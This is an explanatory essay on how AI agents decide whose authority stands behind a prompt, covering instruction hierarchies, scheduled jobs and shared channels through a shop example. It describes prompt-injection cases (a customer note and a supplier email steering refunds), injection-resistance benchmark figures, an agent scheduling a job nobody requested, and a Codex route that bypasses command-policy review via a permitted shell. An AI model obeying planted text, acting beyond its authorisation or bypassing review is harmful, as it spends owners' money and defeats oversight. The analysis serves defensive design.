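# Whose authority stands behind a prompt to an AI agent: scheduled jobs, background workers and group chats

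## What an agent receives when it is given a prompt

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. People use agents to answer customers, change code, keep calendars and move money. An agent usually starts work when it receives a prompt, a piece of text that tells the model what to do. The model generally treats the prompt as an instruction from someone entitled to give it. That assumption is nearly always right when one person types into a private chat window. It becomes doubtful when the text comes from a timer, another program or a chat channel with twenty members, because the model still receives it in the same place and under the same label. Identifying who stands behind the instruction is then partly a problem of computer security, which has long dealt with programs that act for several people, and partly a question of how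 language models respond to text from different sources.

For example, the staff of a small shop might share one agent through a chat channel. The agent can read orders, issue refunds and post messages. Ana owns the agent, meaning she controls its configuration and passwords, and she may have it do all three. Ben may read orders and refund up to $200. Cleo may only read orders. A supplier who is a guest in the channel may not use the agent. These rules are about people, so whether the agent can follow them depends on how much information about people it receives.

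### From trigger to action

Every run begins with a trigger, an event that makes the harness, the ordinary software around the model, call the model. Triggers include Ben's message in the channel, a clock reaching nine in the morning, and a card moving to another column on a task board. The model does nothing until the harness gives it an input.

The harness does much of what people credit to the agent. It assembles the input from standing instructions, a list of tools, earlier messages and the new prompt, then sends it to the model, which returns more text. Sometimes that text contains a request to use a tool, for instance to look up order 1182. The harness decides whether to run the tool and, if it does, adds the result to the input and calls the model again. A single request about a refund can easily take several calls. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's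 models should behave, this loop continues until the model produces a message with a marker that ends its turn.

Only the harness connects to the payment system, and it does so under an execution identity, the account or credential it presents to that system. Suppose that in the shop this identity is a single key that Ana created when she set up the agent, and that it works for refunds of any size. The payment company's log will then show the same account for a $40 refund that Ben requested and a $400 refund that Cleo requested. If the agent uses Ana's key at Cleo's request, it has become what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them.

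### A position in a format

Model providers require the harness to split the input into messages and give each one a role. System messages carry standing instructions, user messages carry requests, assistant messages carry the model's earlier output, and tool messages carry what the tools returned. OpenAI splits the top position in two, keeping system messages for itself and giving developer messages to the companies that build on its models. Partway through Ben's request, the shop's input might contain the following.

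| Role | Content | Where the harness got it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The agent's duties, its tools, and a rule never to refund an order twice | A settings file that Ana wrote |
| User | A request to refund order 1182 because the mug arrived broken | Ben's message in the channel |
| Assistant | A call to the order database | The model's previous output |
| Tool | The record of order 1182, with a note from the customer | The database, and a web form that the customer filled in |

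The model receives the first two columns. The third stays behind in the harness unless a programmer has written code to copy it across.

*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the formats of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which differ in the details. Anthropic's interface returns tool results inside user messages, as specially marked blocks, so anyone inspecting the raw input has to check the type of block as well as the role to tell a request from a search result. Google's interface has separate items for user input and tool results.

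The user role does not identify who wrote a message. It is a position in a format, and the harness fills it with whatever its programmers chose. OpenAI describes the role field as the source of a message, but defines the user role as holding either what end users send or, as "a catch-all", any other data meant for the model. The application sets the roles, and developers may send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including assistant messages that no model produced. When a company reaches the model through the programming interface, the model cannot tell whether there is an end user separate from that company. OpenAI has since revised the document that defines these roles, most recently in August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to them.

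### Why the role matters

Providers train models to rank instructions by their role labels. The idea goes back to *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024), which compared language models to an operating system that runs every instruction in kernel mode, the unrestricted mode reserved for a computer's core software. The paper proposed ranking instructions so that a model follows the higher-ranked one when two conflict.

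Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the order that OpenAI now uses: system above developer, developer above user, user above tool. They also state exactly what the ranking demands. Start with *B*₀, the set of all possible responses, and go down the ranks. For each role *i*, let *C*ᵢ be the set of responses that its instructions allow. Then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1} \cap C_i \neq \emptyset \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

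The model should follow a lower role's instructions if it can do so without violating a higher role's, and otherwise drop them. The system rule forbids refunding an order twice, so the model should comply with Ben's request to refund order 1182 unless that order has already been refunded.

The subscript in the formula runs over roles, not people, so the rule gives the same answer whether Ana, Cleo or the supplier wrote the request. Ana could add a line to the system message saying that only she and Ben may order refunds, but the line is useless unless something else in the input reliably identifies the person asking. She also cannot simply add ranks of her own. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) observes that existing work ties privilege to a few predefined role labels, which are fixed during training. There is no label for someone who, like Ben, may order refunds only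 up to $200.

### Prompt injection

Tool output ranks lowest because of prompt injection, in which a model follows text from an unauthorised source as if it were an instruction. Suppose the customer's note on order 1182, which the harness fetched with the rest of the record when Ben asked about the order, includes an instruction to refund every order from that week. The agent may use the note as information, for example about whether the mug arrived broken, but the customer has no authority to instruct the agent.

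Whether a text is an instruction depends on its context as well as its wording. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an email that a tool returns to an agent whose system message forbids sharing project details outside the organisation. The same email is only information in one context but amounts to a directive to share the details in another.

A cruder but workable test is where the text appears in the input. By design, text in the user role comes from someone whose requests the agent exists to serve, so it has authority by default. OpenAI gives tool output no authority by default, because it could contain text from anyone able to edit a web page or fill in an order form. There are exceptions. A user who asks a coding agent to add a feature presumably wants it to follow the instruction files in the project, so OpenAI tells its models to judge how relevant and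 trustworthy such a file is, and to ask first if following it could have serious side effects.

Ordinary training data probably also teaches models to trust system and user messages. He et al. argue that in the conversation logs from which models learn, the assistant mostly does what these messages ask, so a model would learn to trust them even without special training. The argument is plausible, but they do not measure the effect.

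### How well models keep to the ranking

Current models vary widely in how reliably they follow the higher-ranked instruction. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), a study for the security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 scenarios in which instructions of different rank conflict, running each scenario five times. On average, the models upheld the system message against a user's conflicting request 84.6% of the time, and the user's requirements against instructions in tool output 69.6% of the time. One simulated setting is a retail assistant similar to the shop's agent, in which the stray instruction arrives inside a product description.

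Those averages include models that almost always rank tool output below the user and models that barely do. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every instruction that the researchers planted in tool output, and GPT 5.4 resisted 97.2%. Qwen 3 235B, an open-weight model (one whose maker publishes its parameters), resisted 5.4%. Resistance also depended on the kind of instruction. Across all 32 configurations, planted orders to close other people's support tickets failed 94.0% of the time, while orders to answer in a different language succeeded more than half the time. Adding a detailed warning about injection to the system message raised average resistance from 63.4% to 76.2%, so a warning is useful but does not give enough protection by itself.

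The results on system messages may worry Ana more. When the system message banned one particular tool and the user tried to get the model to use it anyway, the models followed the ban 89.5% of the time on average, but only 53.2% of the time when it banned every tool. A line in the settings file that forbids refunds is a request to the model, and the average model fails to follow such a request about one time in ten, or more often.

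The perfect score for Claude Opus 4.6 also calls for caution. McCauley and colleagues generated their planted instructions from fixed templates, but a real attacker can keep trying new wordings until one works. When Guo and colleagues had people attack GPT-5-Mini adaptively, the model kept to the ranking in 63.8% of cases. Further training on purpose-built conflicts raised that to 88.2%, but some attacks still succeeded.

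*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested the effect of an instruction's position separately from how forceful it sounds. It gave eight models pairs of opposing instructions, either split between the system and user messages or together in the user message. The system position added weight to an instruction for three of the models and had no effect for two. The other three, two Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B, followed the system instruction less often than the comparison with both instructions in one message would predict, so for them the system position seems, if anything, to reduce an instruction's authority.

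*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers an explanation for such failures. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect a text's role from a model's internal activations. The training text was identical for every role, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. On real text, however, they responded to style. When the researchers relabelled the model's own reasoning as user text in a short conversation about gardening, the classifier still gave it an 85% probability of being reasoning and a 2% probability of being user text. These figures come from a single small model, gpt-oss-20b, but user-like text inside tool output caused similar confusion in other models. The confusion also affected behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data through planted instructions, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers found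 the least confusion to 70% where they found the most. So if the customer's note sounds enough like Ben, the model may treat it as Ben's.

### A correct label and the wrong person

Better training should narrow that gap, but it cannot reveal whose words are in the user position. A model that followed the ranking perfectly would obey the supplier as readily as Ana if the harness had put the supplier's words there. A study by He and colleagues found that coding harnesses do this when they delegate tasks or run scheduled ones, turning text that first came in through a tool into a user message.

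In the shop it takes no attacker, only three quite ordinary situations.

A prompt may run long after its author wrote it. Suppose Ana tells the agent in March to refund late orders every Monday. In June, a scheduler submits her instruction as a new user message, though she may have changed her refund policy since March.

Someone else may also edit a prompt before the agent receives it. Suppose Ben writes a card on the task board asking for a $50 refund, and Cleo changes the amount to $150. A background agent then picks up the card and receives the edited text as its user message. Ben was entitled to request either amount but requested only $50, and Cleo wasn't entitled to request either.

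A prompt may also come from one of many people in a shared channel. The supplier writes in the channel that order 1182 should go back for a full refund. The harness gives everyone there the same user role, as did the interfaces that Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*. Unless the harness adds the sender's identity or checks it before calling the model, the supplier's message arrives exactly as Ana's would.

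## Author, sender, trigger and owner: who authorises an action

When Ana sends a request she has written in a private chat with the shop's agent, she starts the run. The agent uses her key and spends her money, and she is responsible if she typed the wrong order number. She is the author, sender, trigger and owner, so nobody needs to ask which role gives the request its authority. A scheduled job or shared channel divides these roles among several people and software. For example, Ana might install a weekly refund job that Ben later edits.

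| Position | Question | Ana's private chat | The job that Ben edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Who wrote the text? | Ana | Ana, apart from one figure that Ben changed |
| Sender or installer | Who submitted the text, or saved it to run later? | Ana | Ana |
| Trigger | What started the run? | Ana's message | The clock |
| Execution identity | Whose credential does the agent use? | Ana's | Ana's |
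| Resource owner | Whose money or data does the action affect? | Ana's | Ana's |
| Answerable person | Who has to put a mistake right? | Ana | Ana or Ben, depending on the mistake |

People answer for a result after the event, and doing so does not by itself authorise anything. Ana may have to cover a refund that the supplier tricked the agent into paying, though she never agreed to it. Any of the other five positions could plausibly be the source of authority.

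### Five rules and three awkward cases

That gives five candidate rules. A request might carry the permissions of its author, of the person who sent or installed it, of whatever triggered the run, or of the person whose credential the agent uses. Alternatively, the action might need the resource owner's permission. A product's run-as setting, which fixes the account a job uses, is a version of the credential rule. Three cases show how these rules differ.

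In the edited job, Ana's original instruction is for the agent to refund late orders every Monday, up to $100 each. Ben changes the limit to $300, and Monday's run includes a $280 refund. That is more than Ben may refund, and Ana has not seen the change, so the agent should refuse.

In the supplier's email case, Ben asks the agent to summarise the shop's inbox. The supplier has written that a batch of mugs was faulty and that the shop ought to refund the buyers every Friday until the batch is gone. The agent writes itself a job to do this. Nobody at the shop asked for the job, so the agent should refuse here too.

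Cleo sends Ana a note proposing a $150 refund. If Ana pastes the note into her own message to the agent and adds "please do this", the agent should pay the refund.

| Authority follows | Edited job | Supplier's email | Pasted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Right answer* | *Refuse* | *Refuse* | *Pay* |
| The author | Refuse, if the harness kept the edit history | Refuse, if the harness can trace the idea to the supplier | Refuse |
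| The sender or installer | Pay | Unclear, because the agent installed the job | Pay |
| The trigger | Unclear, because a clock has no permissions | Unclear, for the same reason | Pay |
| The credential | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| The resource owner | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

The credential rule allows every action because the agent always uses Ana's key. It could work if the agent had a separate credential for each person, but the harness would then need another rule to choose the right one. The trigger rule identifies no one when a clock starts the job, unless we look for the person who set the clock, which turns it into the installer rule.

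The installer rule is easier to repair, but the repair can also block permitted actions. If the harness treated every edit as a new installation, Ben would become the installer and the $280 refund would stop. But suppose the job also posts an apology to the customer, which only Ana may authorise. If Ben corrected a spelling mistake, he would become the installer of the whole job and the apologies would stop.

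Under the author rule, an agent would refuse a refund that Ana explicitly ordered, merely because Cleo worded the request. People often sign letters that others drafted, and those letters carry the signer's authority.

The owner rule gives the right answer in all three cases, but partly by luck, because Ana either sent the request herself or knew nothing about it. If Ben asks for an ordinary $40 refund, the owner has not asked for anything. Under the rule, the agent can approve his refund only by relying on the permission Ana gave him earlier, so it has to establish that Ben is the one asking.

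The case of the pasted text is harder if Ana adds "is this right?" instead of "please do this". The author, sender, trigger and credential are the same, but the agent should now answer her question and not move the money. A better test seems to be whether someone with permission for this particular action endorsed it, and whether anyone has changed its terms since. To apply it, the harness needs to identify both that person and exactly what they agreed to.

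### "Says" and "speaks for"

Computer scientists had precise language for much of this by the early 1990s. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) divides a security decision into two questions, "Who said this?" and "Who is trusted to access this?" Each resource is protected by a guard program, which must answer both before it grants a request. The guard receives statements only through a channel, such as a wire, a network connection or an encryption key, so it has to determine which person made each statement.

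Their theory does this with two relations. "*A* says *s*" means that the guard may proceed as though *A* had uttered *s*, even if *A* was absent at the time. "*A* speaks for *B*", written *A* ⇒ *B*, means that whenever *A* says something, the guard may conclude that *B* says it too. New spokesmen come from a handoff rule, under which anyone who already speaks for *A* can appoint another:

$$\big((A' \Rightarrow A) \wedge A' \text{ says } (B \Rightarrow A)\big) \supset (B \Rightarrow A)$$

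Suppose first that Ben could send requests straight to the refund tool from his chat account *C*. The tool relies on a staff directory *D* to identify Ben's accounts. Let *r* be the request to refund $40 on order 1182.

1. *D* ⇒ Ben. The tool assumes this.
2. *D* says (*C* ⇒ Ben). This is the directory's entry for the account.
3. *C* ⇒ Ben, from 1 and 2 by the handoff rule.
4. *C* says *r*. The request arrives from the account.
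5. Ben says *r*, from 3 and 4.
6. The tool's access rule lets Ben refund up to $200, so it pays.

The first line grants more authority than it needs to, since a directory that speaks for Ben on everything could also order refunds in his name. Lampson and colleagues allow "speaks for" to be limited to certain statements, which here would be only those about which accounts are Ben's.

In the shop, however, requests reach the tool through the agent, which uses Ana's key *K*. By giving the agent her key, Ana in effect said that *K* speaks for her. When Cleo asks for a $400 refund and the agent passes the request on, the tool derives "Ana says: refund $400" and pays. Every step is valid, but the derivation rests on the faulty premise that *K* speaks for Ana whatever the request and whoever made it.

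One remedy is for the agent to quote the person making the request, so that the tool receives "*K* says Ben says *r*" instead of "*K* says *r*". As Lampson and colleagues point out, this does not prove that Ben said anything, because the one quoting him "could be mistaken or lying". The tool must therefore also assume that *K* quotes Ben accurately. That assumption is reasonable if ordinary code in the harness copies the sender from the chat platform's records. It is much weaker if the language model fills in the name, because a message from the supplier might cause the model to write "Ben". The tool must also stop treating what *K* says as if Ana had said it. Otherwise, the agent could leave out the quotation and the request would still carry Ana's authority.

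Quotation also explains the case where Ana pastes in text from Cleo. "Ana says Cleo says *r*" does not imply "Ana says *r*". Ana has to say *r* herself, which she does by adding "please do this". The theory assumes that a guard can tell which of the two statements it has received. When the message is in ordinary English, the model has to interpret what Ana meant, and the theory's axioms don't help it do that.

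### Hardy's compiler

The confused deputy gets its name from a story that Norm Hardy calls "nearly true" in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could give the compiler the name of a file for debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in SYSX, so the company gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory, which also contained the billing records. When one user named the billing file as the place for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had its licence, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

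The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, though only to keep statistics. The compiler held authority from both its licence and the user who ran it, and it could not tell the operating system which one it was using. Hardy adds that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the company granted the licence. The shop's agent could go wrong in much the same way. Ana's key does no harm while she is the only person who can talk to the agent. When she adds the agent to a channel with three other people, it becomes a confused deputy without any change to its code.

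Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. A request to open the billing file on the user's authority would then fail, as it should. But some applications needed more than two authorities, and other things besides files needed protection. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and permit their holder to use it. A user who wants output in a file must give the program a capability for that file. In the shop, Ben's requests would come with a capability for refunds of up to $200, and Cleo's with none. Delegation tokens, which agents can pass to one another along with a task, apply a similar idea.

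The source of an action is harder to trace in a language model than in the compiler, whose code kept its two writes separate, one for statistics and one for debugging. A model produces each tool call from everything in its input. If it reads the supplier's email halfway through a task for Ben and then issues a refund, neither the model nor the harness can reliably identify which text led to it. Capabilities limit the damage, although they don't resolve that uncertainty. An agent that holds only Ben's capability during Ben's task cannot refund more than Ben could, even if the supplier's email misleads it.

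### From the user role to the user

The assumption that a prompt in the user role has the user's authority can be written out as an argument.

1. The request is in the user role.
2. The user says whatever is in the user role.
3. The user wants done whatever the user says.
4. The user has permission for whatever the user wants done.
5. So someone with permission authorised the request.

In Ana's private chat, every premise is close enough to true, which probably explains why the argument feels natural. The second premise is the one that fails in general, because the harness can fill the user role with text that no user sent. The job that the agent wrote for itself would also arrive in the user role.

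If "the user" means everyone in the channel, the second premise is true but the fourth is false. In the simplest treatment of a group, which Lampson and colleagues use, every member speaks for it, so if the supplier asks for a refund, the group asks for one. Such a group can safely hold only the permissions that all its members share, and the supplier has none in the shop. The third premise can fail even when one known person writes every message, as when Ana pastes Cleo's note and asks whether it is right.

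### What the developers' rules leave open

OpenAI revised its Model Spec again on 29 October 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the new edition is founded on faithfulness to human intent, and models should work out what users, developers and OpenAI intend rather than follow instructions literally. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an arrangement in which OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users guide the work within whatever room is left. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March, lists the same three sources of instructions. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the October edition leaves the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged".

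OpenAI tells its models not to treat a prediction of what a user might eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". That counts against the agent's Friday job, however sure the agent is that Ana would approve. Under a new note, models may not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action, so the agent may not write a job to do what it may not do directly. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports an example in which a model booking a business trip must keep to the agreed $4,000 budget and finish within 24 hours, even if exceeding those limits would serve the user's interests.

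The examples have one user, though, and the rules fit a shared channel badly. When two commands have the same level of authority, the later one overrides the earlier. This is sensible when one person changes their mind, such as someone who told the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse and now wants to lift the ban. But if everyone in the shop's channel writes at the user level, Cleo could also lift a ban that Ana imposed.

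OpenAI also moved its rules on controlling side effects down to the user level, where a user can explicitly override them. thezvi dislikes the change but mentions an assessment by Anthropic's model Opus that it makes no functional difference. In a group, the change at least makes it more important to know who may count as the user. The three-way division of sources does not settle this, or whose decision a prompt from an automated system represents.

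Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models takes a different approach, which thezvi describes as emphasizing character and virtue more than rules of action. Good character helps an agent that suspects a trick, but the agent can't use it to determine whether Ben or Cleo wrote the message.

### Speaking, authorising and acting

In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) move the authorisation decision out of the model. They describe a system of agents with three separate structures. The first records who can deliver messages to whom. The second lists, for each protected action, the sets of people or services whose joint signatures are enough to approve it. The third records who can ask a tool to act, and whether the tool checks the signatures first. An agent that forwards the sentence "the expense is approved" only needs to be in the first structure.

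The tool's check does not involve a language model. It accepts a proof if the signatures refer to exactly this action and object, are recent enough, and include every member of at least one qualified set. From this, Zhu and colleagues define the authority cut, the smallest number of signers an attacker must control to get a false claim past the check:

$$\kappa(x) = \min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}_x} |Q|$$

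Here *x* is the action and 𝒬ₓ is the collection of signer sets that can approve it. If Ana alone can approve large refunds, the cut is one. If any two of Ana, Ben and an accountant must sign, the cut is two. This holds only if each signer controls their own credential. If the agent stores both Ana's and Ben's signing keys, an attacker who takes over the agent has enough keys to approve a refund.

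In the experiment most relevant to the shop, researchers gave four models 48 simulated tasks that included invalid proofs. In the invalid-proof trials where the claim behind the request was false, Llama 4 Maverick requested the protected action 54.2% of the time and Nemotron 3 Super 52.1%, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude Sonnet 5. The tool carried out none of these requests. This result follows from the design, but it shows how little the model's judgement affects the outcome when every request has to pass the check. A test that counts only completed actions would therefore rate Llama and Claude as equally safe.

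Telling the models who had made a claim had less consistent effects. In another set of 60 tasks, the researchers compared unsigned claims with claims from a source labelled as verified. Claude never acted on the false claims in either condition, and Llama acted on 98.3% of them in both. Nemotron acted on 50% of the false claims when they were unsigned, none when the source was labelled as verified, and 83.3% when they carried metadata that conferred no authority. The verified label also made it much less likely to act on true claims. Nemotron had no means of checking the claims, and the label seems to have changed how readily it acted without helping it tell true claims from false ones.

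A claim can be false even when its signature is valid. When Zhu and colleagues simulated enough compromised signers to reach the authority cut, Llama requested the action every time and the tool carried it out, but with fewer compromised signers Llama never requested it. Llama was the only model to pass the screening for this test, and the screening partly selected for the expected behaviour, so the result confirms that the mechanism works as designed but is weak evidence about models in general. All the tasks were synthetic, and none of the experiments measures how often real agents fail in these ways.

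### Who has to take part

A check at one tool is of little use if the agent can reach the same result another way. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, therefore start from outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder, and ask which groups of participants, whether people or AI agents, can bring each one about. They look for minimal sufficient coalitions, which are groups that can produce the outcome but could not if any one member were removed. In the shop, where the agent holds Ana's key and no one reviews its calls, the agent alone is the minimal coalition for a refund of any size.

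The researchers examined 13 configurations of three coding agents, Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI, on a list of 599 outcomes. They recorded how many outcomes each configuration could produce and the minimum number of participants each outcome required. In OpenAI's Codex, the mode that asks the user for approval could produce 597 of the outcomes, and the mode called Full Access could produce all 599. The main difference was who had to take part. With approvals on, 279 of the 597 outcomes needed both the agent and the user, and the agent could produce the other 318 alone. Under Full Access, the agent could produce all 599 alone.

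Mode names were a poor guide to what an agent could do in other tools too. OpenCode's Plan mode stops the main agent from editing files with the built-in editor, but the agent can still run shell commands or delegate to other agents. It could produce the same 537 outcomes as in Build mode, each without anyone else's involvement. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell, which cut the number of possible outcomes from 552 to 76.

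Adding agents does not necessarily add checks. When Codex starts a second agent, that agent inherits the first one's permissions, so each can act alone. An added reviewer makes a difference only if the action cannot go ahead without its review. Even then, an agent may be able to bypass the review. Codex's command policy normally sends a forced file deletion for review or rejects it, but an agent could open a permitted shell and run the same command there, where the policy did not check it again. This let the agent delete files inside the project folder without review. The sandbox still blocked deletions outside the folder unless they were approved.

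These figures show what each configuration makes possible, but not how often it happens or how much harm it would do. They also treat a reviewer who approves everything as a full participant, and Chen and colleagues note that human approvers accept most permission requests. A more basic limit is that a participant may be able to produce an outcome without being entitled to. When Codex deletes a file alone under Full Access, no one else has to agree at that moment, but someone chose Full Access, and that choice may amount to authorisation in advance. The coalitions do not show who made the choice, when, or how much that person meant it to cover.

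## Scheduled jobs: prompts written now and run later

Unix computers have run timed jobs since the 1970s with a program called cron. Each user account can have its own table, in which every line gives a time and a command. At that time, cron runs the command as that account. Cron doesn't record who wrote the line. The operating system controls who can edit each table, so anyone who can edit Ana's table can run commands as Ana.

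The arrangement is safe enough on Unix because normally only Ana and the administrator can change her table, and both could run those commands anyway. A command also does much the same thing every time. Agent schedulers weaken both conditions, because several people may be able to edit the table and a model interprets the stored prompt afresh at each run.

### One run in Hermes

Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research, has a scheduler much like cron. Suppose Ana tells it in chat to refund late orders every Monday at nine, up to $100 each. Nous Research's *Cron Internals* describes how the agent handles such a request.

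1. The model calls a scheduling tool, which adds a record to a plain text file called jobs.json. The record contains the prompt, the schedule, the names of any attached skills (reusable files of instructions) and the chat that should receive the result.
2. Every 60 seconds the gateway, the part of the harness that connects the agent to chat platforms, loads the file and picks out the jobs that are due.
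3. For each one it opens a fresh session with no conversation history, although the agent's long-term memory files load as usual.
4. It inserts the skills as user messages and then runs the stored prompt as the task.
5. It delivers the agent's final response and works out the next run time.

Like the skills discussed earlier, the stored prompt presumably enters as user text, so the model reads Ana's instruction much as it would if she had just typed it.

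The saved job contains very little about Ana. The sample job record has sixteen fields, including the time of creation and the number of completed runs, but none for who wrote the prompt or later edited it. A job can send its result back to the chat where someone created it. In the shop, that would identify the channel but not the person.

Other text can be added to a stored prompt before it reaches the model. Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)* explains how one job can take another's latest output as context, which Hermes places above the stored prompt. If a nightly job summarised the shop's inbox and the refund job used that summary, the supplier's suggestions could reach the model in the same prompt as Ana's instruction.

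The agent's own words can also appear in the user role. Hermes can add a job's report to the chat history so that people can reply to it. It writes the report as a user turn labeled with the job's name, because turns must alternate for the history to work with every model provider. When someone merely quotes a report in a reply, Hermes by default marks it as a past delivery so that the model doesn't mistake its action items for a new request.

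### Heartbeats

OpenClaw, another open-source agent, also has a timer that works inside an existing conversation. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the timer sends a fixed prompt to the agent's main session, every 30 minutes by default. The prompt arrives word for word as a user message, under the same system prompt as any other turn.

A heartbeat differs from a Hermes job in what else the model reads. Suppose Ana writes in the channel on Friday that refunds must stop until the payment company fixes a fault. A Hermes job that runs in a fresh session on Monday won't see her message, so it will keep paying refunds unless someone has saved the message to memory. A heartbeat would include the message if the channel is the agent's main session. But the same history might contain Cleo's unanswered request for a $400 refund, and a prompt telling the agent to deal with anything outstanding could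 lead it to pay her.

OpenClaw's default prompt is narrower than that. It tells the model not to infer or repeat old tasks from earlier chats, and to reply with a set phrase if nothing needs attention. This is sensible, since a user who switches on a timer authorises the agent to look around and report, but hardly to move money. But the prompt is still only an instruction, and users can replace it with their own. They can also have each heartbeat start in a fresh session, which keeps out Cleo's request and the rest of the chat history. Hermes also has heartbeats inside conversations, and Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* rules out carrying an old instruction into a conversation that someone has reset or switched.

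### Whose account a job uses

Hermes runs every job with the credentials of the installation the job belongs to. This is reasonable for one person's assistant, but products for organisations have to choose which person's account to use. The table draws on Redpanda's *Run an Agent on a Schedule*, Archestra's *Scheduled Tasks*, Inkeep's *Scheduled Triggers*, Google Cloud's *Schedule chat agent executions*, Anthropic's guide to Claude's cloud scheduled tasks, and Anthropic's *Set up routines*, which covers the Claude Tag agent for team channels.

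| Product | Whose access a run uses | Further rules |
|---|---|---|
| Redpanda | The creator's, without group memberships | Later edits do not change it |
| Archestra | The creator's | Administrators can manage everyone's jobs |
| Inkeep | Nobody's, unless the job names a run-as user | The record stores the creator separately |
| Gemini Enterprise | The user's | The credentials expire every 14 days unless the user refreshes them |
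| Claude scheduled tasks | The account holder's | Teammates do not share the jobs |
| Claude Tag routines | The channel's | A run has the same permissions as a typed request |

Other large products also tend to use the author's access. *Scheduled Agents Are Unattended Agents* (Levi, 2026), a post on a security company's blog, reports that ChatGPT's scheduled tasks run on OpenAI's servers and that consumer schedulers use the apps their author has connected. Agents that run on triggers in Microsoft's Copilot Studio use their maker's credentials. By default, anyone who talks to such an agent can also use its maker's access through it, which Microsoft flags as a data-protection risk.

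Because Redpanda excludes groups, Ana's Monday job will fail if she may order refunds only as a member of a managers' group. Redpanda advises granting her the permission directly. That fixes the job, but she would then keep the permission after leaving the group unless someone removed it.

Unlike the others, Inkeep's arrangement separates who set up the job from whose access it uses. An ordinary project editor can name only themselves as the run-as user, while an administrator can name someone else. Inkeep checks before every run that the named person still has access to the project. A job with no run-as user skips any tool that needs a user's own credentials, so a carelessly configured job is more likely to do too little than too much.

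Anthropic is the most explicit about what a stored prompt proves. It says that when a Claude task starts, the trigger shows only that an authorised session on the account saved the prompt earlier. Claude should carry out the prompt as its assignment, but the prompt isn't live input from the user and cannot count as consent to anything during the run. If a refund needed Ana's approval, she could not give it by writing "I approve all refunds" in the saved prompt. Text that another program sends when it starts a task has even less authority. It arrives in a block that labels it as untrusted data, and Claude should follow instructions in it only if the saved prompt says to.

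Even here, the proof identifies an account rather than a person. Ana can describe a job to Claude and have Claude save it, so the saved wording may not be hers.

### Who can change the job

Suppose the Monday job runs with Ana's access and Cleo can edit its prompt. Cleo may only read orders, but she can write "refund order 1182 in full" into the job and wait for the timer to run it as Ana. She has gained Ana's permissions, or as many of them as the job can use. For a person *e*, the permissions within reach are

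$$P^{*}(e) = P(e) \cup \bigcup_{j \in J(e)} \big(P(r_j) \cap T_j\big)$$

Here *P*(*e*) is what *e* may do directly, *J*(*e*) is the set of jobs whose behaviour *e* can change, *r*ⱼ is the account that job *j* runs as, and *T*ⱼ is what the job's tools allow. This is an upper limit, because the model might refuse. If the refund tool accepts any amount, Cleo could issue refunds of any size through the job. If the tool caps refunds at $100, she could still issue refunds up to that amount, which is more than she should be able to do.

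Restricting a job's tools therefore reduces the damage, but only if whoever edits the prompt cannot lift the restriction. Hermes lets users limit each job's tools, but the operation that updates a job's prompt can also update its tool list.

Redpanda blocks the direct route by letting only the creator change a job's prompt, schedule or timezone, or switch the job back on after a pause. Anyone else with permission to edit the trigger can still change its name and description or pause it. This division is sensible because Cleo may need to stop a faulty job quickly but has no reason to start one as Ana. It also avoids the problem with the installer rule, since no edit changes whose access the job uses. But while Ana is away, nobody else can correct even a spelling mistake in the prompt without setting up a new job under their own name.

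According to Redpanda's documentation, anyone who can edit the agent itself, including its system prompt and its connections to other services, can change what every scheduled run does. If Cleo has that permission, she can still influence Ana's job without editing Ana's prompt, by adding a line about order 1182 to the system prompt. Models are supposed to give that line priority over Ana's prompt.

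The same applies to any file that a job loads. A Hermes job can load skills, and if someone assigns it to a project folder, the instruction files in that folder go into the system prompt. Levi writes that when a job fetches its instructions from a wiki page or shared document, whoever can edit that source can reprogram every future run "without ever touching the schedule". So *J*(*e*) has to include jobs that *e* can influence through a file, as well as those that *e* can open in the scheduler.

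Administrators are a harder case, because someone has to be able to repair other people's jobs. In Archestra, administrators can manage every task in the organisation, but each task still runs under its creator's permissions. If managing a task includes rewriting its prompt, an administrator can use the permissions of any colleague who has scheduled one. Archestra is stricter about conversations, where an administrator can read another user's run but cannot continue it. To carry on, the administrator has to start a new chat, which copies the messages and runs under the administrator's own permissions.

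OpenClaw's *Manage automations* describes a similar power for owners and administrators, who can ask the agent to update any job. OpenClaw logs these requests, but the job keeps its original creator and its existing rules for execution. If Ben were an administrator and rewrote Ana's prompt, the job would still correctly name Ana as its creator, but that wouldn't show who authorised the new text.

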